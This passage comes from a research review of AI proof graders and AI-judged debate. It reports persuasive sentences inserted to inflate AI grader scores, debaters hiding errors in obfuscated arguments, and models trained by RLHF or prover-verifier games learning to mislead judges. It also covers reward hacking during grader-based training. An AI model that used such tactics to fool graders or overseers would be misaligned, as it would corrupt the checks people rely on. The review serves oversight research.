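| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.9% | 1.6% | 83.5% | 3.8% |

The weaker graders accepted nearly everything, so they missed more errors than GPT-5 did but rejected fewer correct steps. Seed-OSS-36B, a mid-sized open model, accepted a step that claimed an equality in general but proved it at only one point. It also accepted a proof by cases that left out a case.

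GPT-5 accepted 6.3% of the flawed whole solutions in Hard2Verify, while GPT-5.2 Pro accepted 38% of flawed university proofs. The gap is partly because a flawed solution in Hard2Verify has about five wrong steps on average, and a grader needs to catch only one to reject the solution. GPT-5 also rejected 6 of the 42 sound solutions (14%), though the sample is too small for a precise estimate.

GPT-5 was better at rejecting flawed solutions than at locating their errors. It rejected 148 of the 158 flawed solutions, but in 41 of those cases the first step it marked wrong was not the first wrong step. It either objected to a sound step or accepted the first error and objected to a later step. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this in 62 of its 143 correct rejections. Experts might disagree about where the argument first goes wrong in some of these cases. But a student or model using the grader's comments to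 repair a proof would often start in the wrong place.

Pandit and colleagues also had each of the three models judge its own solutions. On nearly every problem, the share of steps a model judged correctly was higher than the share it had written correctly. The researchers take this as a hopeful sign that checking is easier than solving, but it shows only that the models did better than a grader that accepts every step without reading it. Such a grader is right only about the steps that were written correctly, so its score equals the share of those steps.

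Stronger models' errors were harder to catch. Claude Sonnet 4 was the weakest of the three solvers, with 4 fully correct solutions out of 72, and all three graders caught its errors most easily. As graders, GPT-5 and Gemini both did worst on errors in Gemini's solutions. A grader's error rate measured on proofs from one generation of models may therefore underestimate its error rate on proofs from the next.

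### Longer texts

A longer proof gives a grader more places to check for a single error. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* reports that the graders' detection rate in the test with altered lines dropped sharply as proofs got longer. *Learning Strategies to Break Judges* (2026) found that strong graders missed deliberately hidden errors more often in research-level mathematics than in olympiad proofs, which are also much shorter.

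AI reviewers of scientific papers also miss most planted errors. *ProReviewer* (2026) presents an AI reviewer and compares it with others on 115 papers, each with one planted error in a finding, a result or a conclusion. The new system mentioned 27% of the errors in its reviews. Three other systems, which ran on a much larger model, mentioned 15% to 21%.

These figures probably understate what the systems noticed. The systems were writing general reviews, not searching for a planted error, and the new system sometimes recorded an error in its notes but left it out of the review. But a reviewer could also get credit for mentioning an error without explaining exactly where it was. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) was stricter, requiring the grader to locate the error as well as identify it. It used language models to plant errors that undermine a paper's key claims, producing 713 paper-error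 pairs.

### Wording that should not matter

The other kind of test changes the wording of a solution but not its reasoning. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) added persuasive sentences to wrong solutions and measured how much the scores rose. They took up to 100 questions from each of six mathematical benchmarks, ranging from primary-school arithmetic to university level. GPT-4o wrote a solution with a deliberate error for each question, and human annotators checked the solutions. Fourteen AI graders then scored each solution from 0 to 5, with and without an added sentence. The sentences made seven types of appeal, such as praise for the grader or a plea for sympathy.

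The table covers the four graders whose results Hwang and colleagues present in most detail. Each grader has 42 results, one for each combination of appeal and benchmark. The averages are calculated from the published scores.

| Grader | Average score without appeals | Average change | Largest rise | Results in which the score rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.15 | +2.4% | 8.0% | 34 of 42 |
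| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.51 | +1.5% | 3.4% | 40 of 42 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3.38 | +1.1% | 5.4% | 30 of 42 |
| GPT-4o | 3.05 | −0.7% | 4.2% | 14 of 42 |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that all 14 graders are vulnerable to persuasion and that larger models are not reliably safer. The results for GPT-3.5 and the two Qwen models support the first claim, but those for GPT-4o do not. GPT-4o's scores fell in two thirds of the results, so the appeals seem to have lowered its scores slightly overall. Hwang and colleagues count any rise in the score as a successful attack, however small, and then average the change over the successes alone. By that measure, a grader whose scores moved at random would appear to be persuaded about half the time, and its average change would be positive.

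The effects are also small. The largest rise in the table was 8.0%, from an average score of 3.88 to 4.19. A bigger problem is that all four graders gave wrong solutions an average of at least 3 points out of 5 even without any appeals. Some of those points may be fair, since a solution with one wrong calculation can contain a lot of sound reasoning, but we can't tell how many without human scores for the same solutions.

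Persuasive appeals still had an effect when the grader compared two solutions side by side. Hwang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-14B two solutions, A and B, to each of 100 problems, and showed each pair in both orders. Without appeals, the model preferred A in 36% of comparisons and B in 41%, and called the rest ties. When A contained an appeal, the model usually preferred it in 40% to 42% of comparisons, though with one type of appeal the figure was 35.5%. B's share hardly fell, so A's gains came mostly from comparisons that would otherwise have been ties. With only 100 problems, chance could explain part of a five-point gain.

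Prompting Qwen2.5-14B to ignore any attempt at persuasion and judge only the solution weakened some types of appeal but not others. Asking the grader to explain its reasoning before it gave a score tended to make the appeals more effective, because the grader often repeated them in its justification. Hwang and colleagues tested both instructions on only one grader and one benchmark.

All 14 graders date from 2025 or earlier, and none reasons at length before answering, so current graders may respond differently. The persuasive sentences were also fixed in advance and not tailored to any particular grader, whereas a model trained with a grader's scores as its reward can learn to tailor its wording to that grader.

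## Debates judged by AI: theory and experiments

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers, and a judge who may know less than either of them picks the winner. Each model can point out errors in the other's argument, which no one did for the graders described so far. In theory, this lets a limited judge settle questions far beyond its own ability, provided that an honest debater can find the flaw in a false argument. In experiments, human judges have become moderately more accurate after a debate. AI judges have improved in some settings, stayed about the same in others, and sometimes become much less accurate.

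### How a debate could help a weak judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a zero-sum game between two debaters. Each debater answers a question, then they take turns making short statements, and a judge decides which of them gave the most useful true information. The proposal rests on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie.

One of their examples is counting primes. Suppose the question is how many primes there are below 16. The answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but a debater called Alice says seven. The judge can add, and can test whether one number is prime, but has no time to test them all. The debate with her opponent, Bob, could go as follows:

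1. Alice has to split her total. She says there are 4 primes below 8 and 3 from 8 to 15.
2. Bob disputes the 3. Alice splits it into 1 prime from 8 to 11 and 2 from 12 to 15.
3. Bob disputes the 2. Alice splits it into 1 prime in 12–13 and 1 in 14–15.
4. Bob disputes the prime in 14–15. Alice has to name it, and says 15.
5. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and Bob wins.

Alice can choose which part to miscount, but the parts must add up to her false total, so at least one is always wrong. If she had said six, she could have given the right number at every step, and Bob would have had nothing to dispute. Each round halves the range, so about 20 rounds are enough to settle a dispute over the number of primes below a million. The judge sees only one path through the argument, but Bob chose that path to expose an error.

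Irving and colleagues state the general result in terms of complexity theory, which sorts problems by the computing they need. Their judge, H, is any algorithm that runs in polynomial time, which means roughly that it stays fast as questions get longer. If a single model presents evidence to this judge, they can together settle the problems in NP, whose answers are easy to check once someone supplies the evidence. With two debaters, the answer to a question q is yes if

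$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1$$

In words, Alice can choose an opening statement x₀, and then a response to each of Bob's replies, so that the judge sides with her whatever Bob says. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the problems of this form make up the class PSPACE. A computer can solve these problems with a modest amount of memory, but possibly only in an enormous amount of time. One example is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves. The theorem is that for every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which perfect play by both debaters gives the right answer.

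### What the theorem takes for granted

Perfect play is a strong assumption. In the counting game, Bob has to know which of Alice's two numbers is wrong. He can count when the numbers are below 16, but for numbers hundreds of digits long he would need more computing power than anyone has. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that the original framework lets the honest debater compute for an exponential number of steps. It presents protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number, even against a dishonest debater who uses exponentially many, but the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that a human could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this written argument can be far too long to produce, even when a version that another AI could check is short.

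The judge also has to be right about the last step of the debate. Irving and colleagues worry that people judge arguments by what they already believe, so a judge might reject a true premise that both debaters accept. They also doubt that people can judge steps they don't understand. In their example, Alice and Bob debate a proof that is thousands of pages long and in a field the judge doesn't know. Alice says that Lemma 23.8 is the first mistake. Bob replies that it follows from an earlier theorem and a definition, and they continue until they disagree about a single inference. A judge may be able to check this inference by its form, without knowing what the terms mean. Alice cannot keep switching objections, because she has committed to where the first mistake is.

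This procedure needs a debater who can find the first mistake, and models often cannot, as GPT-5's results on Hard2Verify showed.

### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested debate with human debaters and judges, and fixed several problems with the rules as they came up. They had no fix for what they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate.

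In the standard example, which again involves primes, x is the product of two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long. A fast test shows that x is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors, and nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to find them. Alice claims that x is prime. To support this, she divides the numbers between 1 and x into ten ranges and says of each one that it contains no factor of x. Both debaters know from the test that at least one of these statements is false, but neither knows which. Bob has to pick a range, Alice divides it into ten smaller ones, and so on.

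If one of the ten statements at every level is false, and Bob can only guess which, he finds the error after five levels in one debate out of 100,000. In the other debates, Alice's argument goes unrefuted. A judge who sees Bob fail to name an error cannot tell whether the argument is sound or contains an error that is hard to find. The judge can't side with Bob whenever he says an error must exist somewhere, because he could say the same about any sound argument.

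### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's task. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, now gives each smaller claim a probability of being true instead of having to name the false one. Alice then picks one claim to pursue and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She gains if she is right about the direction of his error and loses if she is wrong. In the last round, a human judges whether the claim is true.

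Suppose again that one of ten claims is false and nobody knows which. Bob gives each of them a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 when the claim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. Her expected gain is

$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0$$

Alice also gains nothing on average by saying that 90% is too high. She can gain only if she knows more than Bob about where the error is, so she can no longer win with an argument whose flaw is hidden from both of them.

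But Bob can use the same numbers against a sound argument. Suppose all ten claims are true and Alice's conclusion needs every one of them. Bob says that exactly one is false, that he doesn't know which, and that the conclusion therefore fails. He is wrong about the conclusion, but he gives each claim a 0.9 probability of being true, which is off by only 0.1, so Alice gains little by challenging any one of them.

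Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be *stable*. If each smaller claim has at most probability ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρ × ε, for some small number ρ. In their example, an argument claims that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4 regardless of the number of studies. If a conclusion needs all ten of its claims to be true, ρ is 10, because a 10% chance of error in each claim can be enough to make the conclusion certainly false.

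This difference grows with every level of the argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the number of debates training needs to get a useful signal is on the order of ρ to the power of the number of levels. With five levels, that is about 1,000 debates for the majority argument and 100,000 for the argument that needs every claim. The second figure is no better than Bob's blind guessing in the older protocol.

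A mathematical proof usually needs every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say proofs are a likely example of arguments that depend very precisely on single claims, and suggest that debaters could prove the mathematical parts in Lean and debate only the rest. The protocol therefore seems better suited to arguments that weigh many pieces of evidence, as in history or policy, than to informal proofs.

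Several other conditions limit the result:

- An honest Alice must be able to answer every smaller question that her argument raises. If she can't, or if she only knows unstable arguments, the protocol rejects her even when she is right. Instability causes false rejections but doesn't help a dishonest Alice.
- The bound on Bob's computing contains the factor q × 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of parts into which Alice splits a claim. The factor is 128 for two parts and about 10 billion for ten, so in practice she can only use a few parts at a time.
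- The proof shows that a suitable Bob of limited size exists. The procedure that constructs him needs the true answers at every step, so nobody can run it, and it is an open question whether ordinary training would find him.
- The guarantee holds on average over many questions and does not cover any single verdict.

An earlier version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which three of the six authors found and fixed.

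### Early experiments

Irving and colleagues tested debate with a small image classifier as the judge. The judge had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. Its accuracy rose to 88.9% when two debaters chose three pixels each, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but could not lie about them, which gave the honest debater a large advantage that it would not have in a written debate.

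Most of the early work on debate with language models used reading comprehension tasks in which the debaters could read a story and the judge could not. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debate helped judges in this setting. Later that year, Kenton and colleagues tested weak AI judges that could see the same information as the debaters, and found weak effects or none. This raised the suspicion that debate mainly passes on quotations from a text the judge hasn't read, whereas an AI grader checking a proof already has the whole text.

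### Human and AI judges on COVID-19 claims

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested whether debate helps people who already have strong opinions. They recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, and used 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical masks.

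The participants judged each claim true or false, discussed it with GPT-4o for three rounds, and then judged it again. In debates, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite verdicts. In consultancy, a single copy argued for a verdict the researchers had assigned, which was wrong half the time. In both cases GPT-4o had relevant sources that the participants had not seen. The table shows how often the participants were right, across 448 sessions of each kind.

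| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate improved accuracy by about seven points in both groups, but the judges still sided with the wrong debater in 30% of the debates. Much of the benefit came from judges keeping answers that were already right. Judges with mainstream views abandoned about 13% of their initially correct answers after a debate, compared with 36% after consultancy. Consultants arguing for the wrong verdict talked judges out of a correct answer in about half of the 140 sessions where the judges started with one.

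The comparison with consultancy makes debate look somewhat better than it is, because a consultant that has to defend a false answer half the time is a worse adviser than a model that gives its own best answer. The seven-point gain over the judges' own first answers is a fairer measure.

Rahman and colleagues then used AI judges. After a debate, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time and the small model Qwen2.5-7B 70.7%, almost the same as the humans. GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 77.3% when the researchers gave it a persona with the background and beliefs of one of the human participants, and to 78.5% when the debaters also knew the persona. Debate beat consultancy for every type of judge, by 19 points for Qwen. However, the comparison does not include how often these models would have been right without any discussion, so it can't show that debate improved on their own judgement.

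### Code and logic puzzles

Elasky and colleagues studied a task closer to proof grading, in which the judge sees the whole problem and a proposed answer and decides whether the answer is right. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test, all of which a program can mark. A stronger model, the proposer, solved each problem and argued for its solution. In debates, but not in consultancy, a second copy of the same model, the critic, then said whether it agreed with the solution and why. A weaker model gave the verdict.

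The proposer argued for its own answer, and the critic was free to agree with it, so no debater had to defend an assigned position. This makes consultancy a stronger baseline than in the COVID-19 experiment.

The table shows the gain from adding a critic, in points of macro-F1. This score averages how well the judge recognises right answers and how well it recognises wrong ones, so a judge can't do well by always giving the same verdict. The "ability gap" is the difference between the share of problems the debater can solve alone and the share the judge can. The last two columns show how often the judge worked through the problem itself, counting only transcripts where its verdict was correct.

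| Debater and judge | Task | Ability gap | Gain from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 32 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 50 | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 9 | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-OSS-20B | Code | 9 | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 13 | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

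The first three gains are statistically significant and the last two are not. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair shrank to 7.3 points, so the exact sizes of the gains depend on the prompt's wording.

For the three pairs that benefited, the false acceptance rate fell by 7 to 10 points and the false rejection rate barely changed. The critic usually gave the judge something specific to check, such as an input that makes the program fail or an example grid that the proposed rule gets wrong.

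Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objection rather than just summarising it. In the GPT-OSS pair and the smaller Qwen pair, the critic was no better at this than the judge was alone, and the judge stopped checking once it had a critic. Because both conditions failed together in these pairs, the experiment can't show which matters more. The researchers also stress that five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

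Longer debates did not help further. In the pairs that benefited from debate, verdicts based only on the opening statements agreed with verdicts based on the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant did not help either, so the gain there came from the criticism rather than the extra computation.

In those same three pairs, the judges' scores ended up within three points of the critic's, so a judge that copied the critic's verdict would have done about as well. The protocol therefore improved the judges' verdicts mostly by passing on a better model's verdicts, which is safe only if the critic is trying to be right.

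### Little-known scientific facts

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) returned to factual claims and tested both humans and newer AI judges. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten developments that few people know much about, such as supersonic airliners and mirror life (life built from mirror-image molecules). Experts did not check the statements. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three short turns, and the judge chose a statement before and after reading the debate.

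The table shows the results for human judges and for six of the AI judges, which received no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate | Sided with the wrong debater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 41.3% | 57.6% | 42.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 4.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 15.2% |
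| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 21.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | 52.5% |

Among these AI judges, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, and that result was barely significant (p = 0.044). The small model Gemma became significantly worse and ended up no better than random guessing. Claude Sonnet 4 also did worse, although that drop could be due to chance.

Guessing could account for about half of the 16-point gain in human accuracy. The published percentages fit 92 judges, 38 of whom were right before the debate and 53 after it. Because they started below 50%, their accuracy would have drifted back towards 50% if they had been guessing both times. The difference in final accuracy between these judges and the 80 who had a consultant, 48.75% of whom were right, is also small enough to be chance.

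Two other experiments in the paper strengthen the case, because their participants also read a debate before discussing it in groups. Across all three experiments, roughly 48% of about 324 people were right before the debate and 59% after it. The result after the debate is clearly better than guessing, but these judges still sided with the wrong debater about four times in ten.

Carro and colleagues also assigned beliefs to AI judges. Half received a true general belief about the topic and half a false one, for example that supersonic airliners never existed. Debate rarely corrected the false beliefs. When given a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the true statement 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved the most, from 4% to 20%. The prompt asked the models to answer from the assigned viewpoint but also to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons,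 so the judges may have kept some of the false beliefs because they were following the prompt.

### Panels of judges

If one judge errs in 40% of debates, a panel might do better. If each judge is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote of three judges is right 65% of the time, and a majority vote of seven is right 71% of the time. If each judge is right only half the time, a larger panel doesn't help.

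Carro and colleagues grouped their human judges and took each group's majority vote, which was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting the votes by confidence raised accuracy after the debate to 65.3%. Group discussion after the debate left accuracy at about 62%.

They also tested AI panels of three and seven judges. The table shows how often the final answers were right.

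| Panel | Three judges | Seven judges |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, one model | 53.8% | 56.3% |
| Confidence-weighted vote, one model | 55.3% | 62.1% |
| Discussion, one model | 50.0% | 48.1% |
| Discussion, several models | 63.1% | 64.3% |

None of the differences between three and seven judges is statistically significant. The largest difference, for the weighted vote, was not caused by the debate, because the seven-judge panels were already right 63.1% of the time before it.

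The design made large gains from voting unlikely. In half of the panels, the researchers had given most of the judges a false belief, so the majority vote mostly reflected that belief. The results are therefore weak evidence about voting among proof graders, which are not given false beliefs.

When the judges on a panel were copies of one model, they tended to give in to the majority during discussion, whether or not it was right. In three-judge panels, a lone judge with the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. Forcing a panel to agree lowered its accuracy from 49% to 44%. The pattern reversed in panels of different models, and discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in the seven-judge version. These judges also had different personas, so it is unclear whether the variety of models or of personas caused the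 reversal.

### Why the two 2026 papers disagree

Elasky and colleagues found large gains from debate for three weak AI judges, while Carro and colleagues found a significant gain for only one of the judges that had no assigned beliefs. These results conflict partly because Elasky and colleagues compare debate with consultancy, while Carro and colleagues compare it mainly with the judge's own earlier answer. Claude Sonnet 4 scored six points lower after debate than it did in its earlier answers, but it scored eight points lower after consultancy, at 76.6%, so debate did slightly better than consultancy.

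Prior knowledge probably explains most of the rest. The large AI judges already knew most of Carro and colleagues' facts and started at 85% or higher, while the human judges knew few of them and had more to gain. The judges in Elasky and colleagues' puzzle experiments could solve only 12.5% and 28.8% of the puzzles alone, so a good critic could help them a lot. A high starting point explains why a judge fails to improve, but not why Gemma lost 25 points. A weak judge that can't tell which of two fluent arguments is better may let the debate override what it knew.

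Hidden information plays a smaller part than in the older experiments, because neither paper gave the debaters a text that the judge could not see. The two papers differ in whether the judge can check what the debaters say. A judge can work through a program using the input that a critic names. But when two debaters make opposite claims about American aviation policy in the 1970s, a judge with no sources can only go by which claim sounds more plausible.

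The experiments also differ in how much a judge can learn from the debaters' positions alone. Elasky and colleagues' critic chose whether to agree, so its choice was itself a useful hint. Carro and colleagues always had one copy of Claude defend the true statement and another defend the false one, so the judge learned nothing from the fact that a statement had a defender.

The evidence on the **capability gap** between debaters and judge is less clear. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the debaters are moderately stronger than the judge. Among their judges, Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close in ability to the debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and the small open models too far below it. Their human judges don't fit this pattern well, because they improved even though the gap was presumably largest for them. The gap in problem-solving ability also doesn't predict the results of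 Elasky and colleagues. The larger Qwen pair gained with a gap of 9 points, while the smaller Qwen pair gained nothing with a gap of 13. Their narrower measure, whether the critic recognises errors better than the judge, predicted the results for all five pairs. Nobody has yet calculated it for the factual debates.

**Training** cannot explain the conflict, since neither paper trained its debaters. But the lack of training does separate both papers from the theory, which is about debaters who have learned to win. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) came a little closer to the theory by improving the debaters' prompts over 20 rounds of tournaments. The debaters could read a story and the judge could not. Prompts that won more debates also led the judge to the right answer more often, with a correlation of 0.89 in one run. That run had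 only ten questions, and the correlation includes prompts that the researchers had deliberately kept bad, which probably made it stronger. In an example run, prompts based on deception had become more successful at winning than those based on rational argument by the end.

Carro and colleagues also summarise two 2026 experiments that trained the debaters. Wells and colleagues raised accuracy on mathematical problems by training with a weaker judge, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's errors. Kenton and colleagues found that training through debate led to less reward hacking than training on an AI grader's scores alone. Prover-verifier games are a related method that trains a model, without an opponent, to write solutions that a weaker model can check.

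### Do debaters argue better for what they believe?

If it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, a debater should be more convincing when it argues for something it believes. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), much of the same team tested this on 145 questions of opinion, mostly moral dilemmas. They first asked four models each question several times and in different words, and kept only the questions that every model answered consistently. The models then debated each other on both sides of each question, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

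All four models won more often when they defended their own view. But when GPT-5 compared single arguments by the same model, without being told that model's view, it rated the arguments against that view as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also tended to cite more evidence.

The researchers see the higher win rate as support for the idea that lying is harder. A simpler explanation would also account for the odd result about quality. Language models learn from similar data and often share opinions, so a debater that defends its own view is often defending the judge's view too. On a given question, the judge chose the same side in about 85% of the debates, whichever models were arguing. If the judge mostly followed its own opinion, debaters would win more often when defending views they held, even if their arguments were worse. To separate the two explanations, researchers would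 need questions on which the debater and the judge disagree.

When the debaters took turns instead of writing at the same time, the judge favoured the second debater in all but one of the match-ups.

A debater's beliefs can also be false. A model that believes a false lemma can defend it without the difficulty of lying. If its opponent is a copy of the same model, the opponent may well believe the lemma too, and then neither debater will tell the judge that it is false.

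## What happens when a model is trained to please an AI grader

When a system keeps whatever texts the grader passes, or a model learns to write more texts like them, flawed texts can pass far more often than the grader's false acceptance rate suggests. In two projects that trained models to write proofs, outside checks found that the improvement was mostly real. In experiments on medical and scientific answers, a weak grader's scores kept rising after the answers stopped improving.

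### Selection without training

Suppose a system makes eight attempts at a problem it can't solve and keeps any attempt that the grader passes. GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38% of the flawed proofs in QEDBench. If a grader passes each flawed attempt with probability 0.38, and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one attempt passes is

$$1 - 0.62^8 \approx 0.98$$

A model can get a flawed attempt past the grader without intending to deceive it or knowing anything about it. A better grader helps only if the number of attempts stays small. A grader that passes 5% of flawed attempts will pass at least one out of 64 flawed attempts about 96% of the time.

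Errors on the same problem are probably not independent, because one model's attempts often share a flaw. Suppose the grader passes 66% of flawed attempts on half of the problems and 10% on the other half. Its average is still 38%, but the chance that it passes at least one of eight flawed attempts falls to 78%. In the extreme case, the grader passes either all eight attempts at a problem or none. The chance is then 38%, and extra attempts make no difference.

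Dependence between the grader's errors on the same problem therefore lowers the average risk that at least one flawed attempt passes, but concentrates that risk on certain problems. On a problem where the grader passes 66% of flawed attempts, at least one of eight is almost certain to pass.

### How training repeats the selection

Like best-of-n selection, reinforcement learning favours answers that the grader scores highly, but it changes what the model writes over many training steps instead of only picking from answers the model already produces. In a common method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several answers to each problem and the grader scores them. Training then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

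As a simplified example, suppose that in each round the model learns to imitate its accepted proofs, so that each kind of proof becomes as common in the next round as it was among the accepted ones. At the start, 30% of the model's proofs are sound, and the grader accepts 91% of these. Another 69.9% have ordinary flaws, and the grader accepts 38% of these. The remaining 0.1% have a flaw that the grader never detects.

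| Rounds of training | Sound | Ordinary flaws | Unnoticed flaw | Accepted by the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 69.9% | 0.1% | 54% |
| 5 | 96.6% | 2.9% | 0.5% | 90% |
| 60 | 51.1% | 0.0% | 48.9% | 95% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 0.0% | 97.7% | 99.8% |

Rad and colleagues found that when a grader accepts sound answers more often than flawed ones, training works very well for the first few rounds. In the long run, however, the kind of proof that the grader accepts most reliably takes over, even if it was very rare at first. The acceptance rate rises throughout, so it can't be used to detect this shift.

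In real training, developers may stop long before the sixtieth round, and a model may never write a flaw that its grader always misses.

### Two experiments from 2024

Early evidence of this effect came from a study of human judges. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on feedback about which answers people would approve of. People then had a few minutes to check the models' answers to reading questions and programming problems. Training made the answers more convincing but no more accurate. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24% on the reading questions and 18% on the programming problems.

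In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model's solutions easier to check by training it to convince an AI grader. A small model, the verifier, learned to tell correct solutions to school mathematics problems from incorrect ones. A larger model, the prover, learned to play two roles. In the helpful role, it was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. In the sneaky role, it was rewarded for incorrect solutions that convinced the verifier. The researchers repeatedly retrained the verifier on the prover's new solutions, which made the verifier harder to fool. As training went on, people working under time pressure got better at judging the helpful solutions and worse at judging the sneaky ones.

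The researchers could always tell the verifier which solutions were wrong because the school problems, unlike proofs, came with an answer key.

### DeepSeekMath-V2: checking the grader's complaints

Shao and colleagues trained their proof-writing model, DeepSeekMath-V2, in four stages:

1. A grader learned to list the problems in model-written proofs and to match experts' scores, which ran from 0 to 1. Its reward was 1 minus the distance between its score and the expert's.
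2. A second model learned to check the grader's complaints, using expert ratings of the grader's reports. It judged whether the errors existed and whether they justified the score. The researchers then multiplied the grader's reward by this model's rating, so that a right score with invented errors no longer earned full reward.
3. A proof writer learned from the grader's scores.
4. The grader trained again on the writer's new proofs, which were harder to judge, and the cycle repeated.

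The second stage raised the average quality score of the grader's reports from 0.85 to 0.96 without changing how accurately the grader scored proofs. But the second model assigned these quality scores, and its ratings were also part of the grader's reward, so some of the gain could be reward hacking.

In the third stage, the researchers found that the writer was a poor judge of its own work. Asked to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to claim that the proof was correct even when the grader easily found flaws. They therefore added a reward for accurate self-assessment:

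$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m$$

Here s is the grader's score for the proof, s′ is the score the writer gives itself, and m is a rating of how sound the self-assessment is. A writer that claims full marks for a worthless proof gets a reward of 0, while one that admits the proof is worthless and explains why gets 0.24. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment gets 1.

The formula rewards the writer for agreeing with the grader, so it rewards honesty only when the grader is right. Suppose the grader gives full marks to a proof with a fatal flaw. A writer that admits the flaw and scores itself 0 gets a reward of 0.76, while one that claims full marks can get 1.

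The fourth stage has a similar weakness. In the last two rounds, an automatic procedure replaced the experts who had labelled new proofs. The grader examined each proof several times, and the complaint-checking model reviewed any complaints. A proof got full marks if no complaint held up, and a low score if enough of the most severe reports did. The procedure discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement. Repeated grading catches errors that the grader detects only some of the time. But if the grader misses a proof's flaws every time, the proof gets full marks, and the next version of the grader is trained to treat such proofs as correct.

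Some of the published results don't show whether the model wrote better proofs or just got better at exploiting the grader, because the scores came from the researchers' own grader. These include the comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 in-house problems and the gains from repeated revision on the 2024 IMO Shortlist.

The expert-graded results are stronger evidence. Experts judged that the model completely solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO. On the 2024 Putnam, the model earned 118 of 120 points, while the best human score was 90. For each problem it fully solved, the model wrote a proof that passed all 64 of its own gradings. On the other problems, it usually identified real faults in its proofs. Even after heavy selection, then, the proofs this grader ranked highest were not mostly flawed. But these contests are a small sample, and the results do not include a false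 acceptance rate for the proofs the trained model ordinarily writes.

### QED-Nano: do other graders agree?

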